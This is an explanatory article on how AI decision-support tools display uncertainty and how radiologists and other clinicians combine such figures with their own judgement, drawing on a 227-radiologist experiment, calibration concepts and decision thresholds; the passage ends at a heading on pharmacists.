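# How the presentation of AI uncertainty changes professional decisions

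## What does an AI system show when it shows its uncertainty?

A decision-support system is a computer program that gives a professional an estimate or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Radiologists use such programs to find abnormalities on scans. Some judges see a score for a defendant's chance of rearrest, and lenders see one for a borrower's chance of default. Many of these programs now rely on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models that learn patterns from many past cases. These models make mistakes, and most also calculate how strongly the data favour one answer over the others. The program's designer decides how much of that calculation the user sees.

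Showing uncertainty matters because professionals have information that the program lacks. A doctor who can see that the software only just favours one answer may look at the scan again, order another test or trust her own reading. If she sees only the answer, she cannot tell weak advice from strong. Showing the uncertainty does not necessarily improve decisions, because she may ignore it, misread it or believe a wrong figure. Finding out which happens requires experiments with people who do the job.

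### One X-ray, seven displays

Suppose a 30-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and a cough. Her chest X-ray shows a faint line near the top of the right lung. It could be the edge of a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse), a bulla (an air-filled blister in the lung), or a fold of skin. An AI system could present the same analysis to the doctor in any of these forms; the figures are illustrative.

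| Format | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|
| Point advice | "Pneumothorax" |
| Percentage | "Pneumothorax, 70%" |
| Label | "Pneumothorax, medium confidence" |
| Interval | "Probability of pneumothorax: 50% to 85%" |
| Prediction set | "Pneumothorax, bulla or skin fold" |
| Hedged sentence | "The line may represent a small pneumothorax" |
| Abstention | "No AI result for this image" |

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that developers build to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The list is not ranked, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out, so the doctor has to choose among the answers by other means. When the system abstains, she reads the image unaided. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more radical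 division of labour, in which the software alone reports the X-rays it classes as normal and radiologists read only the rest. UK rules currently forbid this because they require a human to sign every report.

Products in use mix the formats. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested hChestXR, a Turkish program that draws a coloured box around the suspicious area, prints "Pneumothorax" and adds a score from 1 to 100. Scores of 50 and above count as high-probability findings. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* tested AI-Rad Companion, which scores findings from 1 to 10 and hides those that score 5 or below. At the hospital studied in *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules*, the Korean program Lunit INSIGHT marked a lesion only when its abnormality score exceeded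 15%.

A doctor therefore cannot tell whether an unmarked X-ray's hidden score is close to zero or just under the manufacturer's cut-off. Researchers sometimes cannot tell either. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* could not check whether hChestXR's scores matched reality because it had no access to scores of 50 or below.

Labels have a different weakness, in that the same label can be right much more often for one kind of finding than for another. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* (López Alcolea, Fernández Alfonso and colleagues, 2024) examined a program at a Madrid hospital. The program draws a solid box around "positive" findings and a dashed box around "doubtful" ones. A senior radiologist confirmed 50% of the doubtful lung nodules but only 17% of the doubtful opacities (hazy or white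 patches). The share was 11% for doubtful pneumothoraces, but that figure is unreliable because only about three of the 784 patients had a pneumothorax. A doctor who learned from nodules what "doubtful" means would greatly overestimate how often doubtful opacities are real.

### Three things a percentage can mean

An AI system may show an outcome probability, such as the chance that a patient has a pneumothorax, or a displayed confidence, which is the chance that its advice is right. For a yes-or-no question, a reader can work out either figure from the other. If the outcome probability is 30%, the likelier answer is "no pneumothorax", with 70% confidence. The information is the same, but a doctor could easily take "no pneumothorax, 70% confident" as an all-clear and "30% chance of pneumothorax" as a reason to order a CT scan.

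When there are more than two possible answers, the confidence figure no longer determines the risk. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. An imaginary model gives the probabilities below, and the right-hand column shows the assumed chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days for people who actually have each condition.

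| Cause | Probability | 30-day risk if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% |
| Muscle or rib pain | 18% | 0.1% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (such as a heart attack) | 18% | 15% |
| Clot in the lung | 8% | 10% |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% |

Point advice would be "reflux", which would be right slightly more than half the time. Anyone who then looked up the danger of reflux would put the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest at 0.1%. The correct figure, found by multiplying each diagnosis's probability by its risk and adding the results, is about 5.6%, more than fifty times as high. Of 1,000 patients with this output, about 56 would die or suffer a cardiac arrest, including 20 of the 40 with a torn aorta.

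Adding "52% confident" to the advice would not fix this. In another of their examples, two patients get the same leading diagnosis at the same 70% confidence. The remaining 30% is assigned to a condition with a 2% risk for one patient and to a different condition with a 90% risk for the other, so their overall risks are 1.3% and 27.7%.

The third quantity is uncertainty about the probability itself, such as a range of 20% to 45% around an estimate of 30%. This is harder to grasp because 30% already expresses uncertainty. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that a doctor who tells a patient that 30 in 100 people like her will die within five years has not told her whether she will be among the 30. An interval around the 30% expresses uncertainty about whether 30 is the right number. More data can narrow that interval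 but cannot remove the element of chance in the patient's own outcome.

Riley and colleagues give the example of CRASH, an online calculator for head injuries. For a hypothetical 54-year-old patient, it shows a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that range is a high risk. They also fitted a model to data from only 500 patients to predict death after a heart attack. For one person, it estimated a 24% risk, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Without the intervals, a doctor could not see that the second estimate is much less certain.

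Even wide intervals can be too narrow, because the usual methods account only for chance differences in which patients ended up in the training data. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied them all to the same 100 women. When only the training sample varied, and each sample held 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for a given woman spanned 4 percentage points on average. An interval on a screen would normally reflect only this variation. When they also varied the modelling method, the way doctors measured the tumours and the hospital that supplied the data, the average span rose to 39 points, and for one woman it reached 99. Average performance over the whole group barely changed.

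### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities can be judged separately on their calibration and their discrimination. Calibration is how closely they match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the X-rays given an 80% probability of disease should show it. Discrimination is how well they separate cases with the disease from cases without it. In a hypothetical example, three programs read the same 100 X-rays, 20 of which show a pneumothorax.

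| Program | Probability shown | X-rays given that figure | Of these, with pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20% | 100 | 20 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Sorter | 60% | 20 | 20 (100%) | 1.00 |
| | 50% | 80 | 0 (0%) | |
| Balanced | 80% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 0.88 |
| | 5% | 80 | 4 (5%) | |

The Flat program is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart, because it gives them all the same figure. Sorter separates the sick from the healthy without error, but its figures are badly calibrated. A doctor who believed them would expect 40 pneumothoraces among 80 healthy people. Balanced does reasonably well at both calibration and separation.

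The last column holds the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of discrimination. The AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher figure to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the figures, so it does not measure calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although even women at extreme risk would then appear safe. A manufacturer's high AUC is therefore no evidence that 80% of the patients given a figure of "80%" have the disease.

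Someone has to set a cut-off to turn probabilities into advice. If Balanced raises an alarm at 80%, it catches 16 of the 20 pneumothoraces. The four it misses are false negatives, and the four healthy patients who set off the alarm are false positives. Its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) is 80%, and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag) is 95%. Lowering the cut-off to 5% would catch every pneumothorax but also cause 80 false alarms. Real systems have the same trade-off. For software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself, Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivity above 99% but specificity of only 28% to 67%, so between a third and nearly three quarters of healthy patients would still go to a radiologist. The right cut-off depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

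Calibration and discrimination both apply to displayed confidence, with right and wrong answers in place of sick and healthy patients. A program that attaches "80% confident" to everything and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't help a doctor decide which advice to doubt. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which the AI's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong. For someone deciding whether to override a particular piece of advice, discrimination matters most, and calibration then determines whether she can take the number literally.

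### Where the figures come from

An image-reading program typically produces a raw score for each possible answer. A standard formula, softmax, converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Hullman and colleagues explain that the formula doesn't make these numbers match actual frequencies, even though they look like probabilities. Developers can correct them using cases kept out of the training data, but the correction depends on new patients resembling those cases. Humpherys and Jones calculate the effect of moving a hypothetical breast-imaging model from a setting with a 90:10 ratio of "probably benign" to "low suspicion" scans to a clinic where the ratio is 60:40. For the same image, an output of 70% "probably benign" should become 28%.

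Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer three routes to a confidence figure, which Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared on medical cases:

- Researchers can read off the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer.
- They can put the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.
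- They can ask the model to state how sure it is.

Ren and colleagues tested 27 methods and found that none was consistently best. Some methods that rely on the model's own statement of its uncertainty did better than the others on two sets of doctor–patient conversations but much worse on cases from medical licensing examinations.

A model's confidence figures depend on how one obtains them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token probability. Average confidence in the same answers rose from 0.15 to 0.73. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so token probability went from doing worse than the models' own stated confidence (0.70) to doing better.

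An AI model's stated confidence often hardly varies. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence in their diagnoses out of five. Their average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.2, with little spread, and the ratings were about as high on cases that divided the dermatologists as on easy ones. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a specialist would therefore miss cases that needed one. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that the stated confidence of two models separated right from wrong answers no better than chance on questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning. Those models had 4 and 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

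### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Changing the display can shift both at once, and average accuracy may not reflect the change. Suppose a doctor makes yes-or-no judgments on 100 X-rays with software that is right on 80 of them, first without a percentage on the screen and then with one.

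| | Without percentage | With percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor follows | 70 | 76 |
| AI right, doctor rejects (underreliance) | 10 | 4 |
| AI wrong, doctor rejects | 10 | 4 |
| AI wrong, doctor follows (overreliance) | 10 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but the doctor now accepts 16 of the 20 errors instead of 10. If those errors are mostly missed pneumothoraces, her patients are worse off, yet a study that measured only accuracy would show no effect from the percentage.

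Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure reliance properly. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. They also describe a problem with the simple definition of overreliance. If a doctor and the software both miss a pneumothorax, her final answer counts as overreliance, although she would have missed it alone. Some researchers therefore record each participant's opinion before showing the advice, then look at cases where only the participant or the AI was right. The participant should switch if the AI was right and keep their answer if it was wrong. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, so most of these measurements concern people with no professional stake in the task.

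### How researchers test a display

Most experiments with professionals are vignette studies, in which participants decide written or recorded cases. Researchers know the right answers, can plant wrong advice and can change the display while holding everything else constant. But the decisions affect no real patient, defendant or client, and the mix of cases is often unusual.

In the hChestXR experiment, Cırıl and colleagues showed 20 X-rays to 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye, first plain and then with the software's marks, a box and a score. The physicians first answered "no pneumothorax" to subtle but real cases 339 times, and in 211 of those (62%) they chose a CT scan after seeing the marks, a large effect on practising doctors. But half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, far more than an emergency department would see, and the software was right every time, so the study could not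 detect overreliance. The main result, a rise in intended CT scans from 8.1% to 26.7%, is weaker than it looks because physicians who answered "yes, pneumothorax" before seeing the marks were counted as not wanting a scan, whatever they would have done next. The study also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the box, since nobody saw the box without the score.

Separating them requires a comparison. Researchers can randomly assign each participant to one of two displays, or they can run a crossover study, in which each participant uses both, usually in random order and some weeks apart so that memories of the cases fade. A crossover study removes the effect of differences between readers, such as speed and caution, because it compares each person with themselves.

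Advice may also arrive either with the case or only after the participant has committed to a judgement. The second arrangement lets researchers see who changed their mind, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used it. Daily work may not follow this order. At the Madrid hospital, according to López Alcolea and colleagues, radiologists read the X-ray before looking at the AI result, whereas the emergency doctors who had ordered the X-ray could see the AI's analysis as soon as they opened the image. Results from one arrangement may not apply to the other.

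Evidence from real decisions comes mainly in two forms. A before-and-after study compares a hospital's or court's decisions before and after the software arrives. The stakes are real, but staff, patients and policies may have changed in the same months. A natural experiment uses an event or rule outside the researchers' control that provides the display for some cases but not for otherwise similar ones. For example, if software marks X-rays only above a fixed cut-off score of 15%, patients at 14% and 16% are nearly alike, so a jump in CT scans between them would suggest that the mark itself caused it. This comparison applies only to patients near the cut-off.

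Every design also needs a definition of a good decision, and most studies count the final answers that turn out to be correct. Hullman and colleagues give two reasons for caution, using the example of a doctor who assesses a photograph of a patient's skin. First, she may correctly judge that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis given the image, but the patient may turn out to have psoriasis. Her answer would be counted as wrong even though she reasoned well. Second, because missing a melanoma does so much more harm than an unnecessary test, she may do better to act as if the patient has melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely.

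## How should an expert use a stated probability, and do radiologists do so?

How likely a disease must be before a doctor acts on it should depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Call the probability of disease p. If she acts, she raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If she does nothing, she misses the disease with probability p. Acting is better when doing nothing has the larger expected cost:

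p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives a rule in terms of odds:

p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or one to four. A doctor who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore act whenever the probability is above 20%, even though a patient at 25% is probably healthy.

### The decision threshold

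How harmful each kind of error is depends on judgement, and the answer differs between patients. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, infer this judgement from the threshold a person chooses. A man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not at a lower risk, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. His threshold is 10%, so he regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. He might use a lower threshold for a worried father of school-age children and a higher one for someone who dislikes invasive procedures. Two doctors can therefore believe the same probability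 and rightly make different decisions.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. In another example from the 2019 guide, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it an equally serious side effect. The drug does more good than harm only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it lowered that risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

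A change in a probability should change an expert's decision only if it crosses the threshold for acting. Suppose a doctor with a 20% threshold thinks a patient has a 60% chance of disease, and an AI system persuades her that it is 90%. She should still do what she was going to do. A move from 15% to 25% is much smaller but should reverse her decision. An experiment that only counts changed decisions can therefore miss how much doctors learned from a display, and one that only records their stated probabilities can find a large effect that would not change any patient's care.

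This assumes the doctor has only two options, but often she can also order another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that she then needs two thresholds. Below the lower one she should neither test nor treat, between the two she should test, and above the upper one she should treat without further testing. If a doctor's upper threshold for a suspected pneumothorax were 80%, the move from 60% to 90% would matter after all, because it would make the CT scan unnecessary.

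The threshold also lets us calculate the harm done by poor calibration. The hypothetical program Sorter ranked patients perfectly but gave all 100 of them a probability of at least 50%, so a doctor with a 20% threshold who believed those probabilities would act on every patient. Since she counts each false alarm as a quarter of a miss, her 80 false alarms would cancel the benefit of finding 20 cases. Balanced, which ranked patients less well, would lead her to act on 20 patients, of whom 16 have the condition. The four false alarms would cancel the benefit of finding one case, leaving a net gain of 15 cases. Vickers and his co-authors call this quantity net benefit and usually divide it by the number of patients.

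### Combining the AI's estimate with one's own

A radiologist has her own reading of the X-ray as well as the AI's probability, so she needs to combine them. She can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Suppose 20% of patients sent for a certain X-ray have the disease. For one patient sent for this X-ray, the radiologist estimates a 60% probability of disease before seeing the AI's estimate of 70%.

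| | Probability | Odds | Compared with the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 0.25 | |
| AI | 70% | 2.33 | 9.33 times higher |
| Radiologist | 60% | 1.5 | 6 times higher |

The multiples in the last column are likelihood ratios. A ratio of 6 means that findings like the radiologist's are six times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the patient's true state, she can multiply the starting odds by both ratios: 0.25 × 9.33 × 6 = 14. Odds of 14 to 1 are a probability of 93%. This is higher than either reader's figure because each separately found reasons to go well above 20%, which averaging 60% and 70% would ignore.

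Independence, however, requires that the AI's figure be no higher when the radiologist's is high, both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. This might be roughly true if the AI had analysed a blood sample. It will rarely be true of two readers looking at the same image, because a harmless shadow that resembles disease is likely to mislead both. The 93% then counts some of the evidence twice. If the radiologist had already taken into account everything the AI picked up, the right answer is her original 60%.

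For cases in between, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, offer a simple model. They treat evidence as a collection of cues and define the overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the human and the AI are equally skilled, each one's evidence (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio) should get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + overlap). Applied to the example, this gives:

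| Overlap | Weight on each reader's evidence | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93% |
| 25% | 0.80 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 79% |
| 80% | 0.56 | 70% |

A radiologist therefore needs to know how much the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, and she can't learn that from the AI's probability, however well calibrated it is. She also has to compare the probability with the base rate. A probability of 30% is evidence for a disease if 15% of patients have it, but evidence against it if half of them do.

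### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared what radiologists do with this ideal. They first circulated the study in 2023, and the figures here come from the August 2026 version. The 227 participants were practising radiologists, most of whom worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for American hospitals. Another 33 worked at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% of the participants had used AI tools for radiology before.

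The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals, so this was a vignette study. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 whose developers trained it on 224,316 X-rays. Its only input is the image. For each finding on a list, it displays an outcome probability, such as a 35% chance of an airspace opacity. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Each radiologist worked under all four resulting conditions.

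Radiologists used a slider to give the probability that each finding was present. If they had not ruled a finding out, they then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, read a summary of its accuracy, and had to pass a quiz. The quiz covered what an 80% prediction means and that the AI had no access to the clinical history. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to radiologists misunderstanding the display.

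The researchers used three designs with different weaknesses:

| Design | Radiologists | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients each, 15 per condition, none seen twice | No radiologist read the same patient with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients each, every patient read in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember earlier readings |
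| 3 | 35 | 50 patients each, first without AI and then with it | A second look could itself change the answer |

The three designs gave similar results. In the second, seeing the AI's probability in an earlier session did not move radiologists' later readings towards it, which suggests that two weeks was long enough for them to forget it.

To decide who was right, the researchers asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, to read every X-ray together with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of the five probabilities they gave was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, which the panel considered present in about 15% of cases.

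### No average benefit from a good model

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists had also estimated probabilities using the clinical history but not the AI. A statistical formula that combined their estimates with the AI's improved on the AI alone, reaching an AUC of 0.88, which would have beaten 86% of the radiologists.

Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap from about 21 percentage points to about 17. But the radiologists came no closer to the panel's verdict. Without AI or clinical history, their estimates were on average 22.6 points away from it, counting "present" as 100% and "absent" as 0%. AI increased this distance by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of chance. It also made the radiologists about 4% slower. The clinical history, by contrast, brought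 their estimates 0.9 points closer to the verdict. This improvement is small, but it shows that they could use extra information and that they had useful information the AI lacked.

The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Seeing the AI's probability made the radiologists more accurate when it was below 20%. When it was in the middle of the range, it made their own probabilities less accurate and their follow-up decisions worse. There were too few figures above 80% to draw a conclusion. The AI helped in cases where the radiologist had been unsure without it, and did harm in cases where the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there.

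Discouragingly, this result suggests that showing uncertainty is not enough to protect doctors from weak advice, since the AI did damage in the cases where it showed that it was unsure. A figure of 40% is a warning when a finding is present in only 15% of cases, even if it may sound noncommittal. The radiologists treated such figures as warnings. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, while an ideal user with the same information would have lowered them.

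The experiment did not include point advice, so it does not show whether the percentages were better or worse than a bare "opacity" or "no opacity" would have been. It does show that radiologists do not combine the evidence correctly, because someone who did could ignore a useless figure and would never do worse, on average, after seeing one.

### Two errors in updating

To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and his co-authors fitted a model to the readings from the second and third designs, in which the same person had read the same X-ray with and without AI. In the model, a radiologist who sees the AI's figure arrives at

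log-odds of disease = b × evidence from the AI + d × her own log-odds without AI

Logarithms turn the multiplication of odds into addition. The weights b and d are both 1 for an ideal user, provided that she measures the AI's evidence by what it adds to what she has already seen. She can go wrong by choosing the wrong weights, by measuring the AI's evidence as if it were independent of hers, or both.

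The researchers use "automation neglect" to mean giving the AI's evidence less weight than the radiologist's own (b < d), and "signal dependence neglect" to mean ignoring the overlap between the two. The best-fitting version of the model included both errors, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own view. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

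With these weights, the radiologist in the worked example would go from 60% to about 72%. That is far below 93%, but fairly close to the 79% that is correct if half the evidence overlaps. The two errors partly cancel when both readers lean toward the same conclusion, which makes it less obvious why AI would ever do harm.

Automation neglect alone cannot make a radiologist's decisions worse than they would be without the AI. Suppose a radiologist acts when the chance of disease is above 20%, and she puts it at 12%. If the AI's figure, correctly measured, multiplies the odds by four, she should raise her estimate to 35%. Giving the AI half the weight it deserves takes her only to 21%, but that is still enough for her to act, as she should. If the AI's evidence is weaker and multiplies the odds by 2.25, the correct figure is 23%, and she stops at 17%. She then misses the chance to correct her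 decision, but she is no worse off than she was without the AI. Someone who moves in the right direction but stops too soon will cross the threshold only when an ideal user would also cross it. Someone who gives the AI too much weight can overshoot the correct figure and cross the threshold when she should not.

Ignoring the overlap is more dangerous because it can send her in the wrong direction. Suppose the same radiologist notices a faint shadow on another X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 18%, just too low for follow-up. The AI shows 30%. Only 15% of patients have the disease, so the AI's 30% alone multiplies the odds by about 2.4. If she treats it as new evidence, she raises her estimate to 35% and orders follow-up.

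But suppose the AI usually gives 40% or more to X-rays with a shadow like this one. Its score then reflects the same shadow she saw, and 30% is low for such an image. If she had known this, she would have lowered her estimate from 18% and left the patient alone. Without knowing it, she would end up at 22%, above her threshold, even if she distrusted the AI and gave its evidence a weight of only 0.26.

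The proof that automation neglect is harmless holds only if the radiologist gives her own view a weight of exactly 1. The estimated weight is 0.88, which is close, but the difference can matter near a threshold. A radiologist who gives her own log-odds a weight of 0.88 turns a probability of 18% into 21% even if the AI adds nothing.

The researchers checked their explanation by sorting the readings by what the AI's figure appeared to show by itself and what it actually added to the radiologist's view. The table gives the change in distance from the panel's verdict, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

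| What the AI's figure added | Share of readings | Observed change | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as much as it appeared to, in the same direction | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Less than it appeared to, in the same direction | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Evidence in the opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The observed changes almost cancel out when weighted by how often they occurred, which explains the flat average. The ideal user would have improved by nearly 8 points overall. The harm is in the bottom row and, to a lesser extent, the middle one, as the theory predicts. The fitted model gets the direction of all three changes right but understates their size, predicting an improvement of only 1.8 points in the top row.

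The evidence for signal dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for poor calibration before fitting the model, the version with signal dependence neglect still fitted clearly better than the others. But the weights on the AI and on the radiologist's own view became nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.64, and all three versions fitted much worse than before. How far radiologists undervalue the AI therefore depends on whether one corrects their stated probabilities. The researchers also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

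### More trust could make things worse

Training radiologists to trust good AI more might do harm if it doesn't also teach them about the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that an informative AI can make a person's decisions worse if she counts shared evidence twice. In the later model by Kong and colleagues, even an improvement in the AI can reduce her accuracy, because it gives her more evidence to double-count. For someone who gives the AI full weight, this can happen once more than half of its evidence overlaps with hers. For someone who gives it a quarter of that weight, the overlap has to exceed 87.5%. Distrust is therefore a crude defence against double counting.

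Kong and colleagues apply their model only to data from 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot, not to data from clinicians. These workers also gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, yet they gained 21 percentage points in accuracy from it. People can therefore still benefit greatly from evidence they underweight when the overlap is modest and the AI has much information that they lack.

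Radiologists also differ from one another. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% of them did better on average with AI and the rest did not. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for traits that separate the two groups, using the same 227 radiologists but all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. He counted an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's. By that measure accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, a gain of half a percentage point. (Most of the findings are rare, so someone who always answered "absent" would also score well.)

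Martin found that radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate to begin with and if their confidence in their own answers matched their accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more. That makes sense, since radiologists need to know when they are likely to be wrong in order to know when to defer. But this is a correlation, so it does not show that teaching radiologists calibration would help them use AI. It was also no longer statistically significant when he used a common alternative measure of calibration.

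### Dividing the cases

If radiologists misuse the AI's probability on some cases, a hospital could use that probability to decide whether each X-ray goes to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who can see the AI's figure. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best such policy, setting the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and trying a wide range of costs for a missed diagnosis. They also estimated how the radiologists weighed false alarms against misses. In the median estimate, a false alarm was half as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of about 33%, though the middle half of the estimates ran from 21% to 56%.

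For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases go to radiologists under the policy, but never more than about 51%, and in most of those cases the radiologist would not see the AI's figure. At the miss cost where costly errors were fewest, the policy led to better decisions than having radiologists read every X-ray, and it saved $4.90 of the $10 spent on their time.

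In the raw results, when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its stated probability helped radiologists, but the AI alone did even better. When the probability was in the middle of the range, radiologists did better without seeing it. A radiologist with AI is therefore the best choice in few cases. If radiologists used the probability ideally, however, most of the cases that justify a radiologist's time would go to radiologists who can see it.

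Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, has since argued publicly for this division. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," he told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), which reports that he and the physician-scientist Eric Topol called in an editorial for a clear separation between the roles of AI systems and radiologists.

The calculation is a weaker argument for this than it may seem. It covers one finding at a time, but a real X-ray can show many, and letting the AI rule out an opacity saves no time if a radiologist still has to look for fractures. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases exactly as they did in the experiment. In practice they would know that the AI had withheld its figure, which hints that the case is difficult, and experiments on abstention test how clinicians respond to that. Finally, the argument for leaving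 the AI out rests on errors that radiologists made after a short introduction to an unfamiliar program. They received no feedback that could teach them when the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. Evidence from hospitals that use AI in screening every day may be a better guide to what radiologists can learn with experience.

### Is a panel's opinion the right standard?

The obvious objection to the experiment is that nobody knows which patients really had the findings. If all five specialists misread an X-ray, a participant who read it correctly counted as wrong. The researchers reply that most of these findings have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious, so using only those patients would distort the sample. The researchers also argue that patients would benefit from readings closer to the consensus of several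 experienced specialists. That seems reasonable for most cases, but it wouldn't help where specialists make the same mistake.

They repeated the analysis with other standards. In one version they replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants. In others they used the panel's average probability without converting it to yes or no, lowered the cut-off for "present" from 50% to 30%, or left out the cases where the panel's average was close to 50%. AI still generally helped when it was confident of absence and did harm when its probability was in the middle range. The average effect varied slightly. AI brought radiologists 0.6 points closer to the panel's unconverted probabilities, but took them 1.9 points further from the assessments of participants who had read the X-rays without the clinical history. No version showed the large benefit that an ideal user would have had.

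The AI's accuracy relative to radiologists is much less certain. When the standard was the participants' average opinion instead of the panel's, the AI was better than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether the participants who set the standard had seen the clinical history. On the cases where the panel was clear, the figure was 61%. Judging radiologists by the average of their peers may favour them, so these figures could be too low, just as 78% could be too high. The finding that radiologists combine the evidence badly holds whichever figure is right, but the recommendation to let the AI decide cases alone requires it to be more accurate on those cases than the radiologists it replaces.

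## Does a confidence score make clinicians more accurate?

The experiment with 227 radiologists had no group that saw AI advice without a confidence display, so it could not isolate the display's effect. Two other experiments, one with practising pharmacists and one with medical students, come closer to isolating it. In both, average accuracy was about the same with and without the display, but people made different mistakes.

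### Thirty pharmacists

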